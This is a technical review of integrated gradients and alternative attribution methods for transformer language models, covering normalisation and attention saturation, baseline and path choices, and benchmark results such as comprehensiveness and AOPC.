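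A more likely cause is that a single gradient poorly approximates what the feed-forward blocks do between the two prompts. The methods disagreed mainly about these blocks and much less about attention heads. Using more gradients also improved the average CPR across 12 combinations of task and model, from 0.46 with input times gradient to 0.82 with five steps of IG and 1.30 with ten. Thirty steps did no better, at 1.29.

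Researchers have measured circular codes in language models and attribution errors on tasks that involve those codes. These experiments did not vary the geometry separately from the rest of the calculation, so we can only infer that the codes cause the errors. A more direct test would compare IG's scores for the weekday plane with the effect of replacing the activation in that plane, then do the same for a concept that lies along one direction.

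Matryoshka attribution, the method that did best in the table, learns its scores by training. At each step it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the lower-ranked ones, and adjusts the scores to preserve the correct answer. The paper proves that, with ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores after one step rank components in the same order as a version of IG that gives extra weight to the middle of the path. Further training takes into account which other components remain. The method has an advantage in this comparison, though, because it trains on the same kind of replacement and logit difference that CPR uses.

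### Replacing the averaged gradient

In their work on neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues replaced IG with a method called RelP because IG can be noisy in deep models and estimating its integral accurately takes many gradients. RelP needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of IG they tested.

RelP treats parts of the model's non-linear operations as constants when it computes the gradient. It does this for the attention weights, the divisor in RMSNorm, and the sigmoid in the SiLU function, z × sigmoid(z). At z = −1, SiLU outputs −0.269 but its true gradient is only 0.072, so input times gradient would credit z with −0.072. RelP uses the sigmoid's value, 0.269, as the gradient, so it credits z with the full −0.269.

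Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient for each, which removes the double counting that input times gradient produces. RelP's rules keep the total credit the same from layer to layer. On subject–verb agreement, RelP found better sets of components than integrated gradients in almost all settings. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and replacing them removed nearly all of it.

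RelP treats attention weights as constant, so a component gets no credit for changing where a head attends. Arora, Acharya and colleagues later tested RelP on the 12 combinations of task and model, and its average CPR was 0.72, compared with 1.30 for ten-step IG. When they also passed credit through the attention weights, the average rose to 0.85. These tests ranked whole heads and blocks, so they don't contradict RelP's success with neurons. They do conflict with the earlier paper's report that RelP was the best method on the same benchmark, though the later researchers tuned IG themselves instead of reusing published results. AttnLRP, which also needs only one backward pass but handles attention differently, averaged 1.32, about the same as IG.

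## What a transformer does along the path from the baseline

With a zero baseline, IG treats α = 0.5 as the halfway point between no prompt and the full prompt. For a transformer, that point can be much closer to the full prompt, because the normalisation layers undo most of the shrinking of the embeddings.

### Normalisation and the start of the path

If an embedding shrinks to a twentieth of its size, the divisor in RMSNorm shrinks by the same factor, so the first block receives almost the same input at α = 0.05 as at α = 1. At α = 0 it receives a vector of zeros. The block's output therefore changes from its baseline value to nearly its final value in a short stretch at the start of the path, where the gradients are huge.

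Suppose that a token's embedding has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and that the output is the first entry divided by the vector's length:

f(h) = h₁ / |h|

Let the real embedding be h = (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1. The output, h₁/|h|, is 0.707 at every α above 0 because h₁ and |h| shrink in proportion. But the gradients at position α are 1/(2α) for h₁ and −1/(2α) for h₂, so they are 100 times as large at α = 0.01 as at α = 1. The gradient for h₂ is negative because increasing h₂ increases the divisor, |h|.

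With m evenly spaced steps, the IG score of h₁ is

0.707 × (1/m) × Σₖ m/(2k) = 0.354 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

and h₂ gets the same score with a minus sign. The sum in brackets is the m-th harmonic number, which grows without limit as m increases. The scores are ±1.27 with 20 steps and ±2.22 with 300, and they never converge.

Real layers add a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which changes the function to

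f(h) = h₁ / √(|h|² + ε)

The output at the baseline is now 0 and the integral is finite, so the scores do converge with enough steps:

| ε | Steps | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.27 | −1.27 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 300 | 2.22 | −2.22 | 0.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 1.27 | −1.27 | 0.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 2.27 | −1.92 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Exact integral | 2.63 | −1.93 | 0.71 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Exact integral | 3.04 | −2.33 | 0.71 |

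With ε = 10⁻⁵, the output completes 90 per cent of its rise before α reaches 0.007. Twenty steps miss almost all of the rise, 300 steps capture about half, and getting within roughly 5 per cent of the full rise takes about 3,000.

Even the exact scores are hard to interpret. The output can't exceed 1, yet h₁ has a score of 2.63. Removing h₁ lowers the output by 0.71, and removing h₂ raises it by 0.29, so both scores greatly overstate the effects of removal. The scores also depend on ε, which exists only for numerical safety. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ changes the output at the real embedding by only a few millionths but changes each score by 0.41.

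The length of this stretch varies between models, because it ends roughly where the shrunken embedding's root mean square exceeds √ε. If the entries of the real embedding are around 0.02 in size and ε is 10⁻⁵, the stretch ends at α ≈ 0.16, and 20 steps would place three points in it. With larger embeddings, the same 20 steps could miss it.

### What this does to a token's score

In the example, both entries belong to the same token, so the token's score is their sum. The large positive and negative parts cancel, leaving an underestimate. With 20 steps, the token gets almost no credit for a change of 0.71. Using the length of the vector of the two products instead of their sum gives an overestimate, because the parts no longer cancel. With ε = 0, the length is 1.80 with 20 steps and 3.14 with 300, although the output is the same all along the path.

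*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the cancellation for LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift. As ε approaches zero, the input-times-gradient scores for each of the layer's outputs sum to zero. The same is true at every shrunken input αx, so the total over a fixed number of IG steps also goes to zero. Individual entries can still have large scores, as h₁ and h₂ do.

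A whole transformer shows this effect only in part, because the normalisation layers rescale the input to each block but not the residual stream itself. When the embeddings shrink, the first block still adds an output of nearly full size to the stream. The second block therefore receives a smaller share of the original word's embedding and a larger share of the first block's output.

Suppose the embedding and the first block's output both have length 1 and are perpendicular. After normalisation, the embedding's share of the second block's input, measured as the cosine of the angle between the embedding and that input, is α/√(1 + α²). This is 0.10 at α = 0.1, 0.45 at α = 0.5 and 0.71 at α = 1. The share rises gradually, so a moderate number of steps can measure its effect well. But IG's scores for a transformer also reflect a sudden change, which the usual step counts may miss.

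Older networks also respond unevenly along the path. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues gradually brightened photographs from black and fed them to an image classifier. By α = 0.6, the activations in the deepest layer they examined pointed in nearly the same direction as for the full image, with a cosine distance below 0.01. That change still had more than half the path in which to happen, whereas a normalisation layer can compress most of it into the first few per cent.

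In tests on image transformers, Mehri and colleagues found that averaging gradients did not help. They covered the highest-scoring parts of the image first and measured how far accuracy fell. The average score over four datasets, where higher is better, was 36.6 for IG with 50 steps, 37.0 for input times gradient and 26.9 for a random order.

LibraGrad, their alternative, changes only the backward pass. Like RelP, it holds the normalisation divisor and some other quantities constant. With this change, a method that adds up scores from every layer improved from 48.1 to 62.8, but input times gradient at the input rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on one dataset of medical X-rays it fell from 25.5 to 21.6. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason gradient scores for the input did badly in these tests.

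### Saturated attention

Saturation also occurs in attention, because the softmax flattens when one position holds nearly all the weight. With two positions, the weight on the first is the sigmoid of the difference between their attention scores, the numbers that go into the softmax. If the difference is 8, the weight is 0.9997 and its gradient with respect to the difference is 0.0003. Input times gradient estimates that reducing the difference to 0 would lower the weight by 0.003, but the weight actually falls to 0.5, a drop almost 200 times as large.

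*AtP* (2024) studies this problem in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an internal activation with its value from another prompt. The estimate is the difference between the two values multiplied by a single gradient. These estimates missed many important components, especially among queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head multiplies together to get its attention scores. Recalculating the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, removed many of these misses.

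IG handles this kind of saturation well if the path moves the difference steadily from 0 to 8, because the path then passes through the steep part of the sigmoid and the average gradient gives the correct change of 0.4997. But the path through a language model moves the embeddings, and the first layer calculates its attention scores from normalised vectors, so those scores barely change once α is large enough for ε not to matter. A head that is saturated on the real prompt is therefore saturated at nearly every point of the path, and IG averages many gradients close to zero. Later layers receive a changing mixture, so their attention can vary more.

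### How attention compensates for a change

The weights in a softmax add up to 1, so lowering one attention score raises the weights of the other positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this can hide an important position. In their example, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values that the head copies from the three positions are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering either of the first two scores moves weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if both scores drop together. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It has the same structure as "superb" and "excellent" in the redundant review, but it arises inside a single attention head.

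Their proof starts from the gradient of the output z with respect to one attention score:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here aⱼ is the score of position j, sⱼ is its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The sum runs over all the other positions. Raising aⱼ moves weight from the other positions to position j. Each unit of weight that moves from position k adds gⱼ to the output and subtracts gₖ. If every position with substantial weight has the same effect on the output, these gains and losses cancel, and the gradient is close to zero even though the output depends heavily on those positions as a group.

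Suppose the scores are 6, 6 and 0, the values are again 1, 1 and 0, and the baseline sets all three scores to 0. The output rises from 0.667 to 0.999. Input times gradient gives each of the first two scores 0.004, while IG gives each 0.166, half the rise. IG avoids the cancellation because both scores increase together from a point where the third position still has weight. This works only if the path changes the attention scores, which it hardly does in the first layer.

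Normalisation causes another kind of self-repair. Removing one component from the residual stream usually makes the vector shorter, so the next normalisation layer amplifies everything that remains. This is why removing h₂ in the example with h₁ and h₂ raises the output from 0.71 to 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair after the removal of attention heads in several models and across the full range of their training text, and identified normalisation as one mechanism. The paper covers only a head's direct effect on the output, not its influence through later components.

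### Evidence from gradient interaction modifications

Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every model and input they tested. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient for each.
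- It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which means dividing the attention scores by a number greater than 1 first.

The halving prevents double counting, as it does in RelP. IG doesn't need this correction when the baseline is zero, because the gradient of such a product, averaged along the path, is already half the gradient at the input.

The higher temperature addresses attention self-repair by spreading the weights more evenly. In the example with scores of 6, 6 and 0, a temperature of 3 raises the third position's weight from 0.001 to 0.06. The gradient then partly reflects what would happen if attention moved away from both useful positions at once.

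The researchers tested these changes on input tokens using comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Higher is better. These are the results for FEVER, a task that involves checking claims against evidence:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
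| Input times gradient | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| With constant divisors and halving | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Full GIM | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

IG was the best of the four on Gemma-2 2B but close to useless on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Most of GIM's advantage over input times gradient came from the first two changes. The higher temperature made little difference on four models and made results worse on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, though Edin and colleagues report that the higher temperature helped on most models across all their datasets.

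These results support the claim that single gradients underrate important tokens in transformers, but they are weaker evidence that attention self-repair causes this. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the higher temperature alters the gradients in several ways, so they can't attribute the improvement to self-repair. They also can't explain the failure on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'.

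Giving full credit to redundant components is also a choice, which the researchers defend with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, although stopping only one would not have saved him. The researchers would give no credit to a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed, because it did not contribute to the original output. Like IG's scores for redundant words, full credit for redundant components does not predict the effect of a single edit.

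### How much saturation matters in practice

Some researchers using these methods report that gradient scores almost match the effects of removing components one at a time, and they doubt that saturation matters much outside constructed examples. Others reply that a softmax saturates where the model has learned to do something reliably, so a method that fails there will miss some of the most important parts of the network.

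Whether one gradient is enough seems to depend on the task and the model. When Arora and colleagues ranked heads and blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, input times gradient did about as well as IG on subject–verb agreement but far worse on arithmetic.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a way to predict where a single gradient will fail. It compares the gradient's estimate with a second-order term, which measures how much the gradient changes as the activation moves to its new value. When that term dominates, the estimate should be poor. For the task of working out which of two people receives something, the theory predicts large errors in Pythia-410M and small ones in GPT-2, so the size of the error can depend on the model even when the task is the same.

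Agreement between gradients and single ablations also doesn't rule out self-repair, because both give redundant positions scores near zero.

### Early tokens and function words

A language model never encounters a prompt at 1 per cent strength during training, so its training does not determine how it should respond to one. Liu and colleagues examined the effect on IG with a text for which LLaMA-3.2 predicts "liberal". Semantic Scope, their method for a single target token, scores each token by the length of its gradient at the real input. It gave the highest score to "Columbia", which they consider the decisive word. A version of IG gave disproportionately high scores to tokens near the start of the text, and "Columbia" did not stand out.

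To find out why, they plotted the length of each token's gradient at several points along the path from a zero baseline:

| Position on the path | Pattern of the gradients |
|---|---|
| α ≈ 0.01 | Very large overall, highest for the first tokens and falling roughly exponentially through the text |
| Intermediate values | Often highest for function words such as "and" |
| α near 1 | The same as Semantic Scope, with "Columbia" prominent |

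The gradients near the baseline are so large that they dominate the average. Liu and colleagues attribute the concentration on early tokens to attention sinks. An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. Because attention weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and the first token is an easy place because every later position can attend to it.

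This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not show the attention weights at small α. Normalisation alone could make the gradients large near the baseline, but it would not explain why the first tokens have the largest. Early tokens may have larger gradients because they can influence the final prediction by more routes, since every later position can pass their information on. Attention sinks may also not be specific to the path, since Liu and colleagues blame them for high scores on early tokens in one of their own methods, which uses only the gradient at the real input.

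Their choice of score probably exaggerated the problem. They multiplied the average gradient by the embedding entry by entry, as IG requires, but took the length of the result instead of its sum. In the normalisation example, the sum stayed near zero while the length grew, because the gradients near the baseline were almost perpendicular to the embedding. If the same happens in LLaMA-3.2, using the sum, as standard IG does, would remove much of the excess in the plots.

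The researchers also used only 20 steps, which is too few where gradients change quickly. In the example with ε = 10⁻⁵, the first twentieth of the path contributes −0.87 to the score of h₂. Using the gradient at α = 0.01 for that whole stretch gives −1.53, while the gradient at α = 0.05 gives −0.35. So whether the start of the path dominates in the estimate can depend on where the first point falls.

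Liu and colleagues conclude that these distortions make IG perform poorly for language models. Their plots show that gradients near a zero baseline can follow a different pattern from gradients at the real text. But the plots come from one example, and they judge "Columbia" to be the right answer based on its meaning and on the method they propose. IG's results are more mixed in the paper's benchmark on six models.

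## Other baselines and other paths

Researchers have tried other baselines and other paths to avoid the distortions near a zero baseline. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so changing the path only changes how this total is divided, while changing the baseline x′ also changes the total.

### What each baseline compares

In a linear model, the score of input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the score is 6 with a baseline of 0, 2 with a baseline of 2, and 0 with a baseline of 3. All three scores are correct, because each measures the change in output from its own baseline. A token that matches its baseline always scores 0, even if the model relies on it heavily.

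These are the main options for text:

| Baseline | What the scores explain | Difficulty for a next-token model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | The prompt compared with empty vectors | No text produces these vectors |
| Padding tokens | The prompt compared with filler | The model may have learned nothing about filler |
| Mask tokens | The prompt compared with hidden words | Most such models have no mask token |
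| Average embedding | The prompt compared with the vocabulary's mean vector | The mean need not resemble any token |
| Counterfactual prompt | The differences between two real prompts | The path passes through blends of words |

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. An output near zero is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions relative to that photograph might partly reflect the alterations. For text, the researchers chose zero embeddings because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero would represent the least important word possible.

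This argument may not carry over to a modern transformer. Its normalisation layers remove most of the information about an embedding's length from the first block's input, so training is less likely to give unimportant words short vectors. A next-token model also has no neutral output, since its probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, for example, the model might already favour "Evaluation" over "Deployment" at the zero baseline, and the scores would not explain that preference.

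Padding tokens extend short texts to a common length so that a computer can process several together. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie very close to a particular word's embedding, which would distort the scores.

Some studies use other placeholders. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for steering language models, uses the embedding of a single space. A space is a real token, but a prompt made only of spaces is unusual text. For conductance, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) sets every token ID in the baseline to 0. ID 0 stands for different tokens in different vocabularies (in GPT-2's, it is an exclamation mark), so the same setting can produce different baselines in different models.

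In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) considered zero, mask, padding and mean baselines for a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is. They kept the start and end markers in place, so those tokens scored 0. Their mean baseline averages all the model's input embeddings. The entries of different embeddings can cancel, so this average may be much shorter than a typical embedding, which would bring back some of the problems near zero.

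Using a counterfactual prompt as the baseline gives the narrowest comparison. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) does this for financial forecasts, using the inputs of one run as the baseline for another, so the scores explain the difference between those two forecasts. For the dog prompt, the baseline could be "Can you stop the baby from". The shared words then score 0, and "dog" gets the whole change in output. Running the model on both prompts would give the same number without any gradients, so word-level IG is useful only when several tokens differ. The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens, and those tokens must line up.

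A baseline with embeddings of ordinary length avoids the huge gradients that normalisation causes near zero. Suppose a token's real embedding and its baseline both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The shortest vector on the line between them has length 0.71, so the divisor in the normalisation layer never comes close to zero.

### A mask that the model has learned

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* solves the baseline problem by training a different kind of model. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model. Its training replaces random tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore them. The share of masked tokens in each block of text varies from none to all, so the mask's embedding can serve as the baseline for IG.

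The paper defines faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, such as masking a token, and a tolerance ξ. An attribution must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** The scores predict the effect of each intervention, so that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. Here Δ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply without running the altered input.
- **Validity:** The model's training included such interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them, so its response is not an extrapolation.

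Replacing a word's embedding with zeros in GPT-2 fails the validity condition, no matter how accurately the scores predict the result. A gradient at the real input can fail the agreement condition, because it measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas masking a word is a large change.

A trained mask meets the validity condition for masking whole tokens. The model trained on whole masks and whole tokens, but the IG path consists of mixtures of the two, so the paper goes too far in describing the entire path as states on which the model trained.

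With enough steps, IG meets the agreement condition for masking a single token if the other tokens stay fixed. It may not meet the condition if all the tokens move together, as in standard IG.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Fine-tuning could add a learned mask to an existing model, but according to the paper the guarantees would probably be weaker. Either way, the attributions explain the newly trained model, so they don't help someone who needs to explain an ordinary model as it is.

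### Paths that stay near real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, keep the model and change the path. Points on IG's straight line can be far from any word's embedding, so the model may respond to them unpredictably. Discretized IG replaces the line with a series of points close to real words:

1. Start at the word's embedding and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
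2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. The "greedy" version picks the one that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3, and the "max-count" version picks the one with the fewest entries to adjust.
3. Adjust the anchor so that every entry lies between the current point and the baseline. If an entry is outside that range, use the current point's entry, moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline.
4. Repeat from the new anchor until the path has m points.
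5. At each point, multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, entry by entry, and add up the products.

For example, suppose the current point is (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0) and m is 10. If the anchor is (3, 5), its first entry is within range but its second is not. The second entry becomes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the next point on the path is (3, 1.8).

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three film-review datasets, SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. These models classify whole texts and do not generate them. The researchers removed or masked the top-scoring 20 per cent of words and measured the change in the predicted class's probability (comprehensiveness) and log-probability (log-odds). They also kept only those words and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell (sufficiency, where lower is better).

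They report that Discretized IG did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST2, the greedy version raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. It also cut the average distance from the path to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229.

Choosing sensible anchors accounted for only a small part of Discretized IG's gain over IG. On IMDB with DistilBERT, log-odds, where lower is better, was −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the best version of Discretized IG. Picking anchors at random from the whole vocabulary gave −0.834, which achieved about 90 per cent of that improvement.

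The choice of baseline mattered more than the path. Sanyal and Ren used padding, but Enguehard ran the same kinds of test with both padding and mask tokens. The comprehensiveness scores on SST2, where higher is better, were:

| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| IG, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
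| Discretized IG, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential IG, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

With the mask baseline, IG beat Discretized IG in 26 of 27 comparisons across the three models, three datasets and three measures. Input times gradient, which uses no baseline, scored 0.112 on DistilBERT in both sets of results, so a change in the test does not explain IG's improvement there.

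In principle, Discretized IG satisfies completeness, but its error is harder to control. Adding steps to IG samples the same line more finely, but with Discretized IG it makes the path longer, and the error grew. Sanyal and Ren instead inserted extra points between the existing ones, which reduced the error for DistilBERT on SST2 from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent but made log-odds slightly worse, from −1.259 to −1.181.

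The method also doesn't follow a straight path, so it doesn't satisfy the set of axioms that only the straight path satisfies. Because step 3 checks each entry separately, rotating the axes of the embedding space could change the path and a word's total score, even if the model's outputs stayed the same.

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) try to keep the path close to the straight line from the mask to the word. They place evenly spaced points on that line and replace each with a nearby word, chosen and adjusted as in Discretized IG. They then insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points.

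The new method was tested with BERT and DistilBERT on the same three sets of reviews, and with BERT on 950 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the model finds the answer in a passage. On SST2 with DistilBERT, the new method's comprehensiveness was 0.389, compared with 0.248 for IG. The gain was much smaller on SQuAD, where the new method scored 0.742 for the first token of the answer and IG scored 0.732.

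The SST2 comparison changes both the path and the baseline. Its figures for IG are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline, whereas Uniform Discretized IG starts from the mask. In Enguehard's tests, IG with a mask baseline reached a comprehensiveness of 0.445 on the same model and dataset. It also had higher comprehensiveness than Uniform Discretized IG in the other five combinations of model and review dataset, although the samples were not all the same. The reported gain on reviews may therefore come entirely from the mask.

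The median completeness error of Uniform Discretized IG was between 15 and 31 per cent, compared with 30 to 110 per cent for Discretized IG in the same study. With 30 steps, Uniform Discretized IG took six times as long as IG, while Discretized IG took twice as long as IG. With 10 steps, Uniform Discretized IG took only twice as long as 30-step IG, and its comprehensiveness was no lower than with 30 steps.

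### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, addresses a different problem. When all the words move together, the half-strength words around "good" may form a sentence with another meaning, or none. Sequential IG handles each word separately:

1. Replace word i with the mask token and leave the rest of the text unchanged.
2. Move word i in a straight line from the mask's embedding to its real embedding.
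3. Average the gradients, multiply by the change in the embedding, and add up the products.
4. Repeat for every word, then divide all the scores by the length of the vector of scores.

Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset when it used the mask as its baseline. It was also much less sensitive than IG to whether the baseline was padding or the mask, as the table shows.

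Before the division in step 4, each word's score equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. But the scores of all the words need not add up to the change in output between the fully masked text and the full text. For BERT on SST2, the sum and the change differed by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG with the same 50 steps.

Enguehard also claims that the method breaks symmetry and gives two interchangeable words as an example. But if the words are equal, masking either one gives the same output, so their total scores are equal. Symmetry can still fail for individual embedding entries.

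Because each word's score is complete, Sequential IG with enough steps gives the same ranking as masking one word at a time, which takes one run per word and no gradients. Sequential IG may do well on the tests largely because they also remove or mask words.

Computing time grows with the length of the text. A 25-word sentence takes 25 times as long as with IG, and 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days with BERT on one graphics processor. Using 10 steps per word instead of 50 lowered comprehensiveness for BERT on SST2 from 0.392 to 0.373, still above the 0.352 that IG achieved with 250 steps in about the same time. Aghababaei and colleagues nevertheless chose IG for their RoBERTa model after comparing methods on performance and computing time.

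### Results on decoder models

The tests on BERT and its relatives are weak evidence about models that predict the next token, which have a different training objective and usually no mask token. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared several attribution methods on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models completed factual statements, predicted a word that depends on an earlier one despite a distracting sentence, and continued Wikipedia biographies.

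The researchers' measure hides random parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its score, then checks how the prediction changes. They report the logarithm of each method's result divided by the result for random scores, so 0 means no better than random. The averages over the six models were:

| Method | Facts | Distant words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
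| Sequential IG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.48 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

Sequential IG did worse than IG on every model for the first two tasks but better on five of the six for biographies, so the advantage it had on BERT did not carry over consistently. In the results for distant words, eight of the ten methods have identical figures for the two Gemma models, which suggests a copying error. IG stays ahead without both models.

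Occlusion is a form of ablation, so if it hid one token at a time and used the same baseline, it would match Sequential IG run with enough steps. Their results differ widely, which suggests that details such as the replacement token, the number of steps or the way of combining embedding entries have a strong effect. The comparison left out Discretized IG and its uniform version, so it doesn't show whether paths near real words help decoder models.

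### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) describes, avoids relying on a single baseline. It draws a baseline x′ from a set of real inputs and a random α between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at that point of the path, and repeats:

score of i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

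Each draw needs only one gradient, because the average is over baselines and path positions together. In a test on 1,000 synthetic examples, the scores settled after 100 to 200 draws. Gradient SHAP, in the table above, uses the same construction.

The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* points out that they therefore explain the gap from an average reference, not the gap between two particular inputs. If every draw returns the same baseline, the method becomes a random approximation of IG.

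Suppose f = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely. With the baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ each score 0.5. With (1, 0), they score 0 and 1, because x₁ does not change. The expected scores are 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 1. They differ even though f is symmetric in x₁ and x₂, because x₁ is 1 in one of the baselines while x₂ is 0 in both.

Averaging over several baselines makes it less likely that one odd baseline will dominate, as *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) argues, but the user must still choose the baselines. That paper describes adding random noise to the input as a common choice, in which case the scores explain the output relative to slightly altered versions of the same input. In particle physics, *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) averages over background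 events, so the scores show what distinguishes a signal from the background.

Text has no equally obvious background set. Sampled prompts would need to have the same number of tokens as the real one and line up with it position by position. Points on the path between two real texts would still mix unrelated sentences. Opposite effects can also cancel. If "dog" raises the logit of "barking" relative to "cat" but lowers it relative to "hound", a background set containing both could give "dog" a score near zero.

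### What a new path cannot remove

A baseline of ordinary length removes the extreme gradients near zero, and a learned mask makes the meaning of the total clearer. Keeping the path near real words reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs, although it is unclear from the tests how much this helps. None of these changes removes the interactions between tokens, because those are part of the function itself.

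The "not good" example, f = g − 2ng, shows what a new path does to an interaction. The output is 0 at the zero baseline and −1 for the full review:

| Path | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words move together (IG) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "Good" moves first, then "not" | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| "Not" moves first, then "good" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Each moves with the other in place | −2 | −1 | −3 |

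The first three paths satisfy completeness, yet "good" can score 1, 0 or −1 depending on the path. The last row shows Sequential IG's scores before rescaling. These match the effect of removing each word but count the interaction twice. All four rows use the same function, which involves no unusual embeddings or normalisation layers.

A counterfactual baseline can avoid the problem by changing only one word. If the input is "not good" and the baseline is "very good", only the first word differs, so "not" receives the whole change in output on any path that keeps "good" fixed. "Good" scores 0 because it is the same in both reviews, so its score doesn't show how much the model relies on it.

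## How well the scores predict what a language model uses

Experiments are needed to tell whether these problems spoil IG's scores for a particular language model. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real prompt, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure the effect on the prediction, plant an answer in the prompt and check whether it gets high scores, or use the scores for a practical task such as steering the model.

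Comparing the scores with the words people pick as important cannot replace these tests. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations, found zero correlation between its measure of faithfulness and agreement with human choices across three models.

### Removing the highest-scoring tokens

A common measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). In the version that Liu and colleagues used to test their Jacobian Scopes, the researchers rank the tokens by score, remove the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and record how the log-probability of the correct next token changes each time. If the three changes are Δ₅, Δ₁₀ and Δ₂₀, then

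AOPC = ½ × 0.05 × (Δ₅ + Δ₁₀) + ½ × 0.10 × (Δ₁₀ + Δ₂₀)

Changes of −2, −4 and −6 would give an AOPC of −0.15 − 0.50 = −0.65. A more negative result is better, because removing the chosen tokens lowered the log-probability more. The formula does not divide by the range of percentages, so the result is useful for comparing methods but is not an average drop in log-probability. Half of the weight falls on the 10 per cent removal and only a sixth on the 5 per cent removal. In a prompt of 100 tokens, even the smallest removal takes out five tokens, so AOPC cannot show whether the single highest-scoring token was the right one.

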